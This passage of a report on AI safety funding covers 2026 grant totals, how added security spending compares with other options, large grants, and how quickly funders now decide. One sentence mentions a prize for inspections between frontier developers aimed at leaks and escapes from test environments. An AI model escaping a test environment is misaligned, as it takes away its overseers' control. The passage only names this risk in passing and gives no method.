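Together with seven smaller funders, they expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though Manifund warns that this total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. This is far more than the $275 million estimated from headcount for 2025. Part of the gap exists because funders announce multi-year grants in a single year, but part is real growth, which makes every option less neglected. If spending grew by the same factor everywhere, the ranking would not change. If it tripled for security alone, from $200 million to $600 million over two years, the next $10 million spent on security would remove only about 0.1 basis points of risk, less than the same amount spent on restraining leaders.

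Funding does not follow the ranking very closely. Coefficient Giving approved the largest single grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which is outside the ranking. That is as much as private funders spend on nuclear security in four or five years, which fits the low estimate for work on war. Astralis is a dedicated funder of international cooperation, and the German GTR AI Safety Fund lists agreements and their verification among its interests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for inspections between frontier developers, aimed at leaks and escapes from test environments. Such inspections would combine auditing with security and need no new law.

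Outsiders can't tell whether the funders' own estimates would support these choices, because few of those estimates are public. A discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests three reasons: people who can do such analyses well are rare, criticising colleagues in a small field is unpleasant, and large funders gain little by publishing because their money doesn't depend on it.

Funders are also deciding faster. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of its grants now need the approval of only one person besides the lead investigator. This speed is valuable when danger may be two years away, but it leaves less time to check whether a promising proposal has been overestimated. A donor who gives more slowly could therefore usefully pay for independent evaluations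 of grants that others have already made.
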